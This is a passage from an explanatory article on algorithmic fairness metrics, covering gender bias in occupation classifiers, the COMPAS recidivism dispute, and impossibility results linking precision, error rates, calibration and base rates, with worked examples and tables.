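In the original set, the classifier correctly labels 900 women as nurses and wrongly labels another 90 as nurses. Subsampling removes 900 of the female nurses, leaving 90 correct labels, but the 90 wrong ones remain. The classifier learned from data in which most nurses are women, so it still readily labels women as nurses when women are no longer the majority of nurses. Orgad and Belinkov explain the reversal in the same way. In this example the TPR gap is 0.10 on all three test sets.

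Orgad and colleagues had already tested a RoBERTa classifier on a subsampled version of the dataset, but they reported a precision correlation of +0.40, not −0.89. The two papers' results nearly match on seven of the nine metrics and differ only on the two precision metrics. The earlier paper reports a sum of precision gaps of 0.015, which would mean an average gap of 0.05 percentage points per occupation. That is implausibly small compared with the TPR gaps, so the earlier paper probably calculated precision differently. The base-rate explanation also supports the later figure.

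The fall in the independence figure is expected. Even a perfect classifier violates independence when women and men have different occupations, as in the original test set, but satisfies it once every occupation has equal numbers of both.

The tenfold fall in separation is more puzzling, because the TPR and FPR gaps hardly changed. Part of the reason may be that the pooled reference changes with the gender mix. In the nurse example, the pooled TPR is 0.89 when 91% of the nurses are women, and the TPR for male nurses is far below it. With equal numbers of men and women, the pooled TPR is 0.85, halfway between the two groups. If the only possible predictions are "nurse" and "not a nurse", the summed divergence for nurses falls from 0.036 to 0.020, although neither group's TPR has changed. This is much less than a tenfold fall, so something else probably contributed, but Orgad and Belinkov do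 not isolate the cause.

### Are balanced test sets better?

Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets because a measure of a model's bias should not pick up bias in the data. This makes sense for comparing classifiers across datasets with different gender mixes, but it is less convincing as a general rule.

Precision and sufficiency describe the people who receive a given prediction, so they depend on who is in the pool. A recruiter who searches real biographies for nurses will find mostly women, and in the example 91% of the women labelled as nurses are nurses. The subsampled test set would suggest 50%. Balancing can also hide a problem, because a classifier that selects far fewer women than men in practice may select equal shares on a test set in which the two groups have the same occupations.

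A test set can also be balanced in more than one way. Oversampling and subsampling both produce equal numbers, but the sufficiency figure was 0.74 with one and 9.15 with the other. Precision, sufficiency and independence seem better measured on the mix of people the classifier will be used on, with that mix stated. TPR and FPR gaps already remove most of the effect of base rates, so they can do what Orgad and Belinkov want balancing to do.

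They also advise measuring several metrics or justifying the choice of one. Of the 36 papers on reducing gender bias that they reviewed, only two measured more than three extrinsic metrics on any task, and most gave no reason for their choice of metrics. One of the two was the earlier paper by Orgad and colleagues.

### Language models as classifiers

The older studies trained a classifier on thousands of labelled biographies. Researchers now often give a biography to a general-purpose language model and ask for the occupation, without any further training. The biographies are the same, but the studies measure different things:

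- *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) has the model choose between the true occupation and one fixed alternative. It compares accuracy for women and men within each occupation and reports the root mean square of the gaps. The result depends partly on the alternative, because a choice between surgeon and nurse may invite a stereotype that a choice between surgeon and painter does not.
- *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses Llama-3.1-8B on 391,895 biographies. Each audit takes the people who work in one sector and compares how often the model assigns women and men to a particular occupation in it. This is a form of conditional independence, which even a perfect model fails if women and men in the sector have different occupations.
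- *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) has the model choose among four occupations and measures only the absolute TPR gap, on the grounds that the FPR does not apply to a four-way task. But the FPR can apply if one treats each occupation as a separate yes-or-no question, as Orgad and Belinkov did with 28.

All three use only the model's final choice, not its confidence. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 for men and 0.55 for women. It is right every time for both groups, so the TPR gap is zero, but a slightly harder set of biographies could produce many more errors for women. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) argues that equalized odds overstates fairness for this reason and proposes a measure that accounts for the model's certainty. Czarnowska and colleagues had already recommended using at least one metric based on predictions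 and one based on probabilities.

Methods that reduce one kind of measure can increase the other. Shi and colleagues used two measures to compare ways of making an occupation classifier fairer: the root mean square of the TPR gaps, and how much the groups' score distributions differ. Adversarial debiasing reduced the TPR measure from 15.59 to 13.51 but raised the distribution measure from 6.67 to 10.89.

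The choice of gap matters most when it decides which model someone will use. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, propose choosing among language models, other classifiers and human experts with a single formula:

utility = accuracy − λ × gap − cost

The decision maker sets λ according to how much accuracy they would give up for a smaller gap. Suppose the college sets λ to 1 and its three classifiers cost nothing to run. Their accuracies are 0.80, 0.89 and 0.79.

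| Gap in the formula | Utility, Classifier 1 | Utility, Classifier 2 | Utility, Classifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.62 | 0.49 | **0.79** |
| TPR | **0.80** | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Precision | 0.50 | **0.89** | 0.34 |

Each gap makes a different classifier the best choice. With a smaller λ, such as 0.2, the most accurate classifier, Classifier 2, would be the best choice whichever of the three gaps the college used.

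## Which criteria conflict, and why

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute used the same data. They disagreed because ProPublica, a US news organisation, compared error rates, while Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, compared precision. When base rates differ between groups, a classifier with equal precision for those groups will almost always have unequal error rates.

Through a public records request, ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters kept only the pretrial scores and matched them to court and jail records. Label 1 means a new arrest within two years. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and ProPublica treated medium and high as predictions of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts in the first four rows of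 this table. The rates are calculated from those counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, rated medium or high (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Did not reoffend, rated medium or high (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, rated low (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders missed (1 − TPR) | 28% | 48% |
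| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| FOR | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica based its case on the FPR and the share of reoffenders that COMPAS missed. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a medium or high rating, and COMPAS missed white reoffenders far more often than Black ones. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company argued from predictive parity, meaning that people with a risky rating reoffended about equally often in both groups. Even on ProPublica's counts, the precision gap is only four percentage points.

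Chouldechova examined the same 6,150 defendants, and found that 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race and had roughly equal precision for any cut-off of 4 or above, but the FPR and the share of reoffenders missed differed between the two groups at every useful cut-off. Some critics had objected that ProPublica's cut-off was too low and that only people scoring above 7 should count as high risk, but the error-rate gaps were still large at that cut-off.

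A mistake in ProPublica's data affects precision more than the error rates. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that ProPublica applied its two-year cut-off incorrectly and so included too many reoffenders in its sample. Correcting the mistake lowers the reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The error rates hardly change, because each is calculated only among people with the same label. Precision falls because the correction removes reoffenders from the group rated risky. If the overall error rates stay exactly as ProPublica found them, precision drops from 0.61 to about 0.52.

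### Chouldechova's equation

Chouldechova explains the conflict with an equation that comes directly from the confusion matrix. Take a group of n people with base rate p.

1. The group has pn people with label 1, so TP = TPR × pn.
2. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), so FP / TP = (1 − precision) / precision.
3. Multiplying the two gives FP = TPR × pn × (1 − precision) / precision.
4. The group has (1 − p)n people with label 0. Dividing FP by this number gives the FPR:

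FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR

The first factor depends only on the group's base rate. If the base rate differs between two groups, precision, TPR and FPR cannot all be equal across them unless both sides of the equation are zero.

Suppose the college wants a precision of 0.80 and a TPR of 0.80 in both groups. The equation then fixes the FPRs:

group A: (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.20

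group B: (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.05

The equal-opportunity version of Classifier 2 has these rates, so equal precision and equal TPR can coexist even when base rates differ by 30 points. The conflict arises only when FPR must also be equal. In both groups, the college admits one person who would not finish for every four who would. But group B has four times as many people who would not finish as people who would, while in group A the numbers are equal. The college therefore admits a much smaller share of the people who would not finish in B than in A.

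When precision is equal and reoffending rates differ, the equation makes some gap in error rates unavoidable, but it doesn't fix the size of the gap or which error rate has to differ. It therefore only partly explains the gaps in COMPAS's error rates, which Chouldechova describes as a direct consequence of those two conditions. If precision for Black defendants had stayed at 0.63 and COMPAS had flagged 52% of Black reoffenders, the same share as for white reoffenders, the FPR for Black defendants would have been 33% instead of 45%. Lowering it to the white rate of 23% at the same precision would have meant flagging only 38% of Black reoffenders.

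The one useful exception is a classifier with no false positives. Suppose the college selects half of the people in each group who would finish, and nobody else. Precision is then 1, the TPR is 0.50 and the FPR is 0 in both groups. Matsui Smola and Smola show that all three rates can be equal across groups only if a classifier has no false positives or no true positives.

### Independence with separation

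Chouldechova's equation involves only one half of sufficiency, equal precision across groups. Matsui Smola and Smola prove what happens when any two of the full criteria (independence, separation and sufficiency) hold together. Each of their three proofs assumes that the groups' base rates, p(A) and p(B), differ, and splits a group's average into the parts contributed by people with each label or each score.

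A group's selection rate is base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR. Separation makes the TPR and the FPR the same in both groups, so subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives

selection gap = [p(A) − p(B)] × (TPR − FPR)

Independence requires this gap to be zero. Since the base rates differ, the TPR must equal the FPR, so people with label 1 are no more likely to be selected than people with label 0. For a score, the same calculation applies at every threshold. People with label 1 and people with label 0 therefore have the same score distribution, and the score carries no information about the label.

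Without separation, the selection gap has three parts:

selection gap = p(A) × TPR gap + [1 − p(A)] × FPR gap + [p(A) − p(B)] × (TPR − FPR in group B)

The college's classifiers divide up as follows:

| Classifier | From the TPR gap | From the FPR gap | From the base rates | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.095 | 0.225 | 0.400 |
| 3 | −0.090 | −0.0975 | 0.1875 | 0 |

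Classifier 1 meets separation, so its selection gap comes entirely from the difference in base rates. Classifier 3 selects the same share of each group only because its TPR and FPR are both higher in group B, by just enough to cancel the effect of that difference.

Bargh and colleagues prove the same result and show it on a graph with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical. Once a group's selection rate is fixed, its possible pairs of rates lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the base rate. If the college selects 40% of each group, the lines are

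group A: TPR = 0.8 − FPR

group B: TPR = 2 − 4 × FPR

Classifier 3 is on both lines, at (0.08, 0.72) for A and (0.275, 0.90) for B. Separation requires both groups to be at the same point, and the lines cross only at (0.40, 0.40). A classifier at that point does no better than choosing 40% of applicants at random.

A hypothetical bank that shortlists mortgage applicants illustrates the conflict between separation and independence. In this example, 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers would repay. The bank could satisfy separation by shortlisting, in each group, 70% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, but it would then shortlist 43% of experienced workers and 34% of young workers. Alternatively, it could satisfy independence by shortlisting 30% of each group, still including 70% of those who would repay. It would then shortlist 26% of the young workers who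 would not repay, but only 10% of such experienced workers, which violates separation.

The conflict matters for public authorities that check only selection rates. Under an assessment framework from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, organisations that use profiling to choose people for closer investigation must compare each group's share of the people chosen with its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues show that requiring these shares to match is the same as requiring independence. If base rates differ, any profile that meets this requirement and predicts better than chance must therefore have unequal error rates.

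### Independence with sufficiency

If base rates differ between two groups, no score can satisfy both independence and sufficiency, however accurate it is. A group's base rate is a weighted average of the frequency of label 1 at each score, where the weights are the shares of the group with each score. Independence makes the shares the same in both groups, and sufficiency makes the frequencies the same, so satisfying both would make the base rates equal.

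For a yes-or-no classifier, a group's base rate equals selection rate × precision + (1 − selection rate) × FOR. Classifier 3 selects 40% of each group, but the base rates are 50% in A and 20% in B, so its precision or FOR has to differ between the groups. Both are higher in A. Classifier 2 has the same precision and FOR in both groups, so its selection rates have to differ, and it selects 60% of A and 20% of B.

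### Separation with sufficiency

For yes-or-no classifiers, the two previous arguments lead quickly to the third conflict. Under separation,

selection gap = base-rate gap × (TPR − FPR)

The difference between two rates cannot exceed 1, so the selection gap is at most as large as the base-rate gap. Under sufficiency, precision and FOR are the same in both groups, and subtracting one group's base rate from the other's gives

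base-rate gap = selection gap × (precision − FOR)

Sufficiency makes the selection gap at least as large as the base-rate gap. The college's base rates are 30 points apart. Classifier 1, which meets separation, has a selection gap of 18 points, and Classifier 2, which meets sufficiency, has a selection gap of 40 points.

A classifier that meets both criteria must have a selection gap of exactly 30 points. That requires a TPR of 1, an FPR of 0, a precision of 1 and an FOR of 0, so every prediction is correct. (A classifier that is wrong about everyone also qualifies, since reversing its predictions makes it perfect.)

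The proof for scores is similar. Under sufficiency, each score has one frequency of label 1 that holds in both groups. Give each person the frequency that belongs to their score, and call the average m₁ among people with label 1 and m₀ among people with label 0. Separation makes m₁ and m₀ the same in both groups. The average over a whole group is its base rate, so for each group

p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀

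Subtracting group B's equation from group A's gives

p(A) − p(B) = [p(A) − p(B)] × (m₁ − m₀)

It follows that m₁ − m₀ = 1. Both are averages of frequencies between 0 and 1, so m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0. Everyone with label 1 therefore has a score that only people with label 1 receive, which means the score predicts the label perfectly.

### Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem

The last proof used only averages, so it doesn't need full separation. Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown that the conflict arises even with balance, which requires only that people with the same label have the same average score in each group. Their theorem concerns calibration within groups, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class.

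"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" examines three criteria: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who don't. It proves that a score can meet all three only if the available information allows perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. Darlington found the same two exceptions in 1971.

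In the college example, let x₁ be the average score of people who would finish and x₀ the average score of people who would not. Balance makes these averages the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's overall average equal to its base rate. That gives two equations:

group A: 0.5 × x₁ + 0.5 × x₀ = 0.5

group B: 0.2 × x₁ + 0.8 × x₀ = 0.2

Their only solution is x₁ = 1 and x₀ = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. The simplest is to give everyone the base rate as their score, which meets all three conditions but is useless for choosing between applicants.

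Converting either classifier's decisions into scores does not avoid the theorem. Suppose the college gives a score of 0.80 to everyone Classifier 2 selects and 0.05 to everyone else. These scores are calibrated in both groups. But they are not balanced in either class, because people who would finish have an average score of 0.77 in A and 0.65 in B, and people who would not finish have an average score of 0.23 in A and 0.09 in B. If the college instead gives 0.80 to everyone Classifier 1 selects and 0.20 to everyone else, the scores are balanced in both classes and calibrated in A. In B, however, only 50% of the people with a score of 0.80 would finish, and only 6% of those with a score of 0.20.

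The theorem holds for any method of assigning scores, including a judge's estimates of risk. Kleinberg and colleagues even assume that the scorer knows the true frequency of label 1 for every combination of features and may assign scores partly at random. A real scorer knows less, so more data or a better algorithm would not remove the conflict unless prediction became perfect.

Relaxing the conditions slightly does not remove the conflict either. Kleinberg and colleagues prove an approximate version of the theorem, in which each condition has to hold only to within a margin ε. The data must then come close to allowing perfect prediction or to having equal base rates, and the permitted distance shrinks to zero as ε does. Matsui Smola and Smola give an explicit limit proportional to the margins.

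They also show that their proof covers a 2024 result by Stewart and colleagues, which replaces calibration with a weaker condition. Under that condition, a group's average score may differ from its base rate, as long as the difference is the same in both groups. Balance is still impossible without perfect prediction, so the conflict also applies to a score that overstates everyone's risk by the same amount.

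Chouldechova's result is easy to confuse with that of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, but neither follows directly from the other. Chouldechova shows a conflict between equal precision and equal error rates for yes-or-no predictions at one threshold. The other result is about the scores themselves, where calibration at every score conflicts with balance, meaning equal average scores across groups among people with the same actual outcome. Calibration doesn't guarantee equal precision at a threshold, and balance doesn't guarantee equal error rates.

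The two results also have different exceptions. The college that selects half of the people who would finish, and nobody else, meets all of Chouldechova's conditions without predicting perfectly. It does not meet Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions, because they also require calibration among rejected applicants. A third of the rejected applicants in A would have finished, compared with a ninth in B, so no single score for them can be calibrated in both groups.

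### More than two outcomes

With more than two labels, a classifier can sometimes satisfy both independence and separation while its predictions remain informative about the label. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that this is possible exactly when the differences between the groups' base rates cancel out in the classifier's predictions.

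Suppose the college's applicants could fail, pass or earn a distinction. In each group 40% would fail. In group A, 20% would pass and 40% would earn a distinction, while in group B, 40% would pass and 20% would earn a distinction. Suppose the classifier can recognise likely failures but treats future passes and distinctions alike. Its error rates and selection rates can then both be the same across groups, because the groups differ only in their split between passes and distinctions, which the classifier doesn't tell apart. Grazioso and colleagues expect this to be very rare in practice, since there is no reason for a group difference in the data to match a distinction that a particular model fails to make.

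The other two conflicts remain. The proof for independence and sufficiency works separately for each label, so the number of labels makes no difference. For separation and sufficiency, Grazioso and colleagues assume that a group's mix of labels differs from the population's and that the classifier gives that group at least one prediction which people with every label sometimes receive. Take the people who receive that prediction:

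1. Sufficiency requires the group's members among them to have the same mix of labels as everyone else who receives it.
2. Separation means that people with a given label are equally likely to receive the prediction whatever their group.
3. Both can be true only if the group had the same mix of labels as the population to begin with, which contradicts the assumption.

### Which combinations can hold

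The conflicts leave a good deal of room for equalising individual rates. In *Maximal Fairness*, Defrance and De Bie (2023) examined combinations of seven equalities between two groups: the five rates, accuracy, and the ratio of false negatives to false positives. (They call equal FORs "predictive equality", which Bargh and colleagues use for equal FPRs.) They count a combination as possible if it works for a range of unequal base rates and leaves the cells of the confusion matrix some freedom to vary.

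All 21 pairs are possible. Of the 35 combinations of three, only five are, and no combination of four is. Simple algebra shows what each of the five requires:

| Three equalities | What they require | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, TPR, FPR | TPR = FPR | Random selection |
| TPR, FPR, accuracy | TPR = 1 − FPR | Classifier 1 |
| TPR, precision, ratio of false negatives to false positives | Nothing more, because the ratio follows from the other two | Equal-opportunity version of Classifier 2 |
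| FPR, FOR, ratio of false negatives to false positives | Nothing more, for the same reason | The previous case with labels 0 and 1 swapped |
| Precision, FOR, accuracy | Precision = 1 − FOR | Precision of 0.90 and FOR of 0.10, selecting 50% of A and 12.5% of B |

The first combination in the list is possible only for a classifier that does no better than chance. In the third and fourth combinations, the third equality follows from the other two. The remaining two both include accuracy, which counts false positives and false negatives together. A classifier that predicts better than chance can therefore equalise only two of the five basic rates, unless it has no false positives or no false negatives.

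Defrance and De Bie leave the question of which combinations are worth having to later research. Some compatible pairs are clearly unattractive. For example, the college could equalize TPR and FOR across the two groups by selecting 500 people from A and 800 from B, but 620 of those 800 would not finish.

The table below lists every pair of the five rates, then the combinations that involve a full criterion. It covers cases with two labels and unequal base rates, and leaves out classifiers that do worse than chance or give everyone the same prediction.

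| Pair | Can both hold? | Example or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates and equal TPR | Yes | The bank that shortlists 30% of each group and 70% of those who would repay |
| Equal selection rates and equal FPR | Yes | Select 300 from each group, with an FPR of 0.20 |
| Equal selection rates and equal precision | Yes | Select 200 from each group, of whom 160 would finish |
| Equal selection rates and equal FOR | Yes | Select 500 from each group and miss 50 who would finish |
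| Equal TPR and equal FPR (separation) | Yes | Classifier 1 |
| Equal TPR and equal precision | Yes | Equal-opportunity version of Classifier 2 |
| Equal TPR and equal FOR | Yes | Select 500 from A and 800 from B, with a TPR of 0.90 |
| Equal FPR and equal precision | Yes | Select 125 from A and 200 from B, of whom 80% would finish |
| Equal FPR and equal FOR | Yes | Select 550 from A and 280 from B, with an FPR of 0.20 |
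| Equal precision and equal FOR (sufficiency) | Yes | Classifier 2 |
| Independence and separation | Only in one case | Selection is random with respect to the label |
| Independence and sufficiency | Never | None |
| Separation and sufficiency | Only in one case | Prediction is perfect |
| Separation and equal precision | Only in one case | There are no false positives |
| Separation and equal FOR | Only in one case | There are no false negatives |
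| Sufficiency and equal TPR | Only in one case | There are no false negatives |
| Sufficiency and equal FPR | Only in one case | There are no false positives |
| Calibration within groups and balance for both classes | Only in one case | Prediction is perfect |

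## How large the conflict is in practice

The impossibility proofs show that some gaps must remain when base rates differ, but not how large they are. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) derives an equation that comes closer to showing their size. For any yes-or-no classifier, it links the gaps in precision, FOR, TPR and FPR to the size of the classifier's errors and to how unevenly the groups are spread across the two labels.

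### The accounting identity

Taking every gap as group A's rate minus group B's, the identity is

w₁ × precision gap + w₀ × FOR gap + (precision − FOR) × (v₁ × TPR gap + v₀ × FPR gap) = mean squared error × difference in group share

- To get the mean squared error, give everyone the classifier selects a score equal to its precision in the two groups combined, and everyone else a score equal to its combined FOR. The error is the average squared distance between these scores and the labels.
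- The difference in group share is A's share of the people with label 1 minus A's share of the people with label 0. It is zero when base rates are equal.
- w₁ is the share of all people whom the classifier selects, multiplied by A's share of them and by B's share of them. w₀ is the same product for the people it doesn't select.
- v₁ and v₀ are the same products for people with label 1 and people with label 0.
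- "Precision − FOR" uses the combined rates. It is near zero for a classifier that is barely better than chance.

A gap therefore counts for more when it concerns many people and both groups are well represented among them.

Classifier 1 has a combined precision of 0.683 and a combined FOR of 0.119, which give a mean squared error of 0.150. Group A makes up 500 of the 700 applicants who would finish (71.4%) and 500 of the 1,300 who would not (38.5%), a difference of 0.330. The total is 0.150 × 0.330, or 0.0496 when calculated from unrounded values. The difference in group share is the same for all three classifiers, so their totals differ only because their mean squared errors do.

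| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.150 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| From the precision gap | 0.0293 | 0 | 0.0450 |
| From the FOR gap | 0.0203 | 0 | 0.0300 |
| From the TPR gap | 0 | 0.0086 | −0.0070 |
| From the FPR gap | 0 | 0.0219 | −0.0162 |
| Total | 0.0496 | 0.0305 | 0.0518 |

Classifier 1 meets separation, so its total comes from the gaps in precision and FOR. Classifier 2 meets sufficiency, so its total comes from the gaps in TPR and FPR. For classifier 3, precision and FOR contribute 0.0750 and TPR and FPR contribute −0.0232, so the two contributions partly cancel.

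The proof uses the law of total covariance. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Under this law, if people are sorted into classes, the overall covariance equals the average covariance within the classes plus the covariance between the class averages. Let G be 1 for people in A and 0 for people in B, and let Z be the score described above.

1. Sort people by prediction. Inside each class, the covariance of Y and G is the precision gap or the FOR gap, multiplied by the two groups' shares of the class. Z is the average label in each class, so the covariance between the class averages is Cov(Z, G). Hence Cov(Y, G) = precision and FOR terms + Cov(Z, G).
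2. Sort people by label. Inside each class, the covariance of Z and G gives the TPR or FPR term. The covariance between the class averages is Cov(Y, G) × (m₁ − m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the average scores of people with label 1 and label 0.
3. Combining the two steps, the four terms add up to Cov(Y, G) × [1 − (m₁ − m₀)].
4. Because Z matches the frequency of label 1 in the combined population, 1 − (m₁ − m₀) equals the mean squared error divided by the variance of Y. Cov(Y, G) divided by the variance of Y is the difference in group share, which gives the identity.

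All four gaps can be zero only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, the two familiar exceptions to the conflict.

Better prediction reduces the total, so Elzayn and Goldin regard accuracy and fairness as complements. A change that leaves the error unchanged can only redistribute the total among the gaps, and a change that adds errors increases it. For example, the equal-opportunity version of Classifier 2 removes the TPR gap's contribution of 0.0086 but creates a 15-point FOR gap that contributes 0.0231, and the total rises from 0.0305 to 0.0391.

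Gaps with opposite signs cancel, so the total can be small even when the gaps are large. Suppose half of each group would finish the course, and a classifier is right about 90% of the people in A and 60% of those in B, both among those who would finish and among those who wouldn't. The precision and TPR gaps are then +30 points, and the FOR and FPR gaps are −30 points. The total is zero, although the classifier is far less accurate for group B.

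### The same COMPAS errors, shared out differently

ProPublica's counts for COMPAS give a total of 0.0263, with each gap measured as the rate for Black defendants minus the rate for white defendants. The precision and FOR gaps contribute 0.0116, and the TPR and FPR gaps contribute 0.0147. The TPR and FPR gaps are several times as large as the precision and FOR gaps, but the contributions are close because the identity multiplies the TPR and FPR gaps by the combined precision minus the combined FOR, which is only 0.30.

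In the next table, the total numbers of true and false positives and negatives across both groups match ProPublica's counts, and only their split between the groups changes. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Gap | Actual | If error rates were equal | If precision and FOR were equal | If TPR and FPR gaps were −6 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 4 | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| FOR | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
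| TPR | 20 | 0 | 39 | −6 |
| FPR | 21 | 0 | 35 | 6 |

Every column has the same total. Meeting sufficiency exactly would nearly double the TPR gap, and meeting separation exactly would triple the precision gap. At least one of the four gaps would be 8 points or more no matter how the errors were distributed. The three hypothetical columns were calculated arithmetically, and a model trained on these data might not be able to achieve them.

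### Experiments with trained models

Elzayn and Goldin checked the identity on COMPAS and three other public datasets, which cover income (Adult), credit risk (German Credit) and bank marketing. They trained four kinds of model on each, starting with one feature and adding more, but never included group membership as a feature. They then adjusted the scores to match the observed frequencies in the combined population. The gaps in calibration and in average scores added up to nearly the total that the identity predicts. Because the identity is mathematically true, this match only suggests that the estimates are sound. More informatively, the total fell roughly steadily as the models gained features, while its division between the gaps shifted and some gaps changed sign.

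They also applied fairness methods from Fairlearn and from AI Fairness 360, another open-source library. Methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to increase the other. They also tended to reduce accuracy, which raised the total. As the researchers increased the penalty on a logistic regression for unequal average scores among people with the same label, those gaps shrank, but calibration within groups got worse and the total grew. When they penalised only the gap among people with label 1, the gap among people with label 0 also shrank on some datasets, but on COMPAS it moved so far that its sign reversed.

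### Keeping calibration and equalising one error rate

A developer who insists on calibration within groups can still hope to equalise one error rate. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, worked out what this costs. They use versions of the error rates that suit scores. The generalised FPR is the average score of people with label 0, and the generalised false negative rate is the average of 1 − score among people with label 1. For a calibrated score in a group with base rate p,

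generalised false negative rate = [(1 − p) / p] × generalised FPR

The two generalised error rates can therefore only rise or fall together. For the calibrated scores of 0.80 and 0.05 based on Classifier 2, the generalised false negative rate is 0.23 in group A and 0.35 in group B, and the generalised false positive rate is 0.23 in A and 0.09 in B.

If the college wants equal false negative rates and cannot predict any better for group B, it must predict worse for group A. Pleiss and colleagues' method picks members of A at random and replaces their scores with A's base rate, 0.5, which keeps the scores calibrated. Doing this to 44% of the group raises both its false negative rate and its generalised false positive rate to 0.35, so the gap in false positive rates between the groups grows from 0.14 to 0.26.

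Equalising the generalised FPRs instead is impossible here. Group B's would have to rise from 0.09 to 0.23, but it would reach only 0.20 even if everyone in B received the group's base rate as a score.

Pleiss and colleagues prove that, as long as the scores stay calibrated and the better predictions are out of reach, no other method makes fewer errors. They nevertheless call the result unsatisfactory, since it helps nobody in the worse-served group and discards information about people chosen by lot. They tried it on three datasets:

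- On Adult, they equalised the generalised false negative rates of women and men when predicting high incomes. The FPR gap widened.
- On records of heart disease in 906 adults, they equalised a weighted sum of the two error rates, with false negatives counting three times as much, between middle-aged people and seniors. The sums were almost equal to begin with, so this cost little. Each group could still suffer more of one kind of error.
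- On COMPAS, they tried to equalise the generalised FPRs of Black and white defendants. This was infeasible for the same reason as in the college's group B.

They conclude that it may be better in practice to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a relaxed form of both. On COMPAS, they expected better data or features for the group with the higher error to help more.

### How often small tolerances are enough

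In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) object that hardly anyone needs rates to be exactly equal. They ask how many combinations of rates become possible when each gap only has to stay within some tolerance.

For TPR, FPR and accuracy, the answer is a formula. If base rates differ by d and every gap may be up to γ in either direction, with γ no larger than d/2, the possible share of all pairs of FPR and false negative rate is

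4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

With a tolerance of 5 points, this is 75% when base rates differ by 20 points and 100% when they differ by 10. However, equal accuracy is an easy condition to meet, and Classifier 1 satisfies all three exactly.

Bell and colleagues found no formula for the case that includes precision, so they divided every rate into steps of one percentage point and had a program list the combinations in which the gaps in precision, TPR and FPR all stayed within the tolerance. The program found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, there were still many combinations when base rates differed by less than 20 points. Combinations were most common when both base rates were near 50%, and more common at high precision than at low. The counts include every mathematically consistent combination, whether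 or not a model could produce it.

Bell and colleagues then used real records of exam results, loans, diabetes and other outcomes, with 32 combinations of an outcome and a group attribute. For each combination, a program searched for a set of people of a given size in which 70% had label 1 and every group's precision, FPR and false negative rate was between 0.8 and 1.2 times that of a reference group.

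| Result | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Possible at every size | 15 |
| Possible only at some sizes | 14 |
| Never possible | 3 |

In the 15 unrestricted cases, base rates differed by less than 12 percentage points. Low base rates made the task harder. No size worked for a German exam, where base rates were 27% among rural students and 9% among urban ones. Every size up to 55% of the population worked for long commutes, where base rates by race ranged from 49% to 69%.

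This evidence has three weaknesses. First, the program had access to everyone's label when it chose the set. As Bell and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment therefore shows that a suitable set exists, but not that a model could find it. Second, the test is lenient when few people are selected. If a college selects so few people that it misses 96% of the future finishers in one group and 90% in the other, the ratio of the missed shares is 1.07, which passes, even though the TPRs are 4% and 10%. Third, the three rates do not include the FOR. In the last column of the COMPAS table, the precision, TPR and FPR gaps are all about 6 points or less, but the FOR gap is 16 points.

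### One adjustment in eight domains

A developer may find it hard to close even one kind of gap. Narla (*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, 2026) tested Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which follows Hardt and colleagues' method of adjusting a trained model's decisions by group. The eight evaluations covered criminal justice, income, law school, two kinds of lending, healthcare, education and a benchmark collection, with two or three models in each. Two of them used the same law school data, so there were seven independent sources.

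Narla set the tool to equalise selection rates and measured the gap between the most and least selected groups on new data:

| Gap before adjustment | Models | Gap shrank | Gap grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 to 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

On the law school data, one model's gap fell from 35 points to 3. Four of the five failures in the top row disappeared when Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, and the fifth disappeared when the tool chose its thresholds on records the model had not trained on. The failures in the bottom row were small. The largest was an increase from 0.9 to 3.1 points, and a gap that starts so close to zero has little room to fall.

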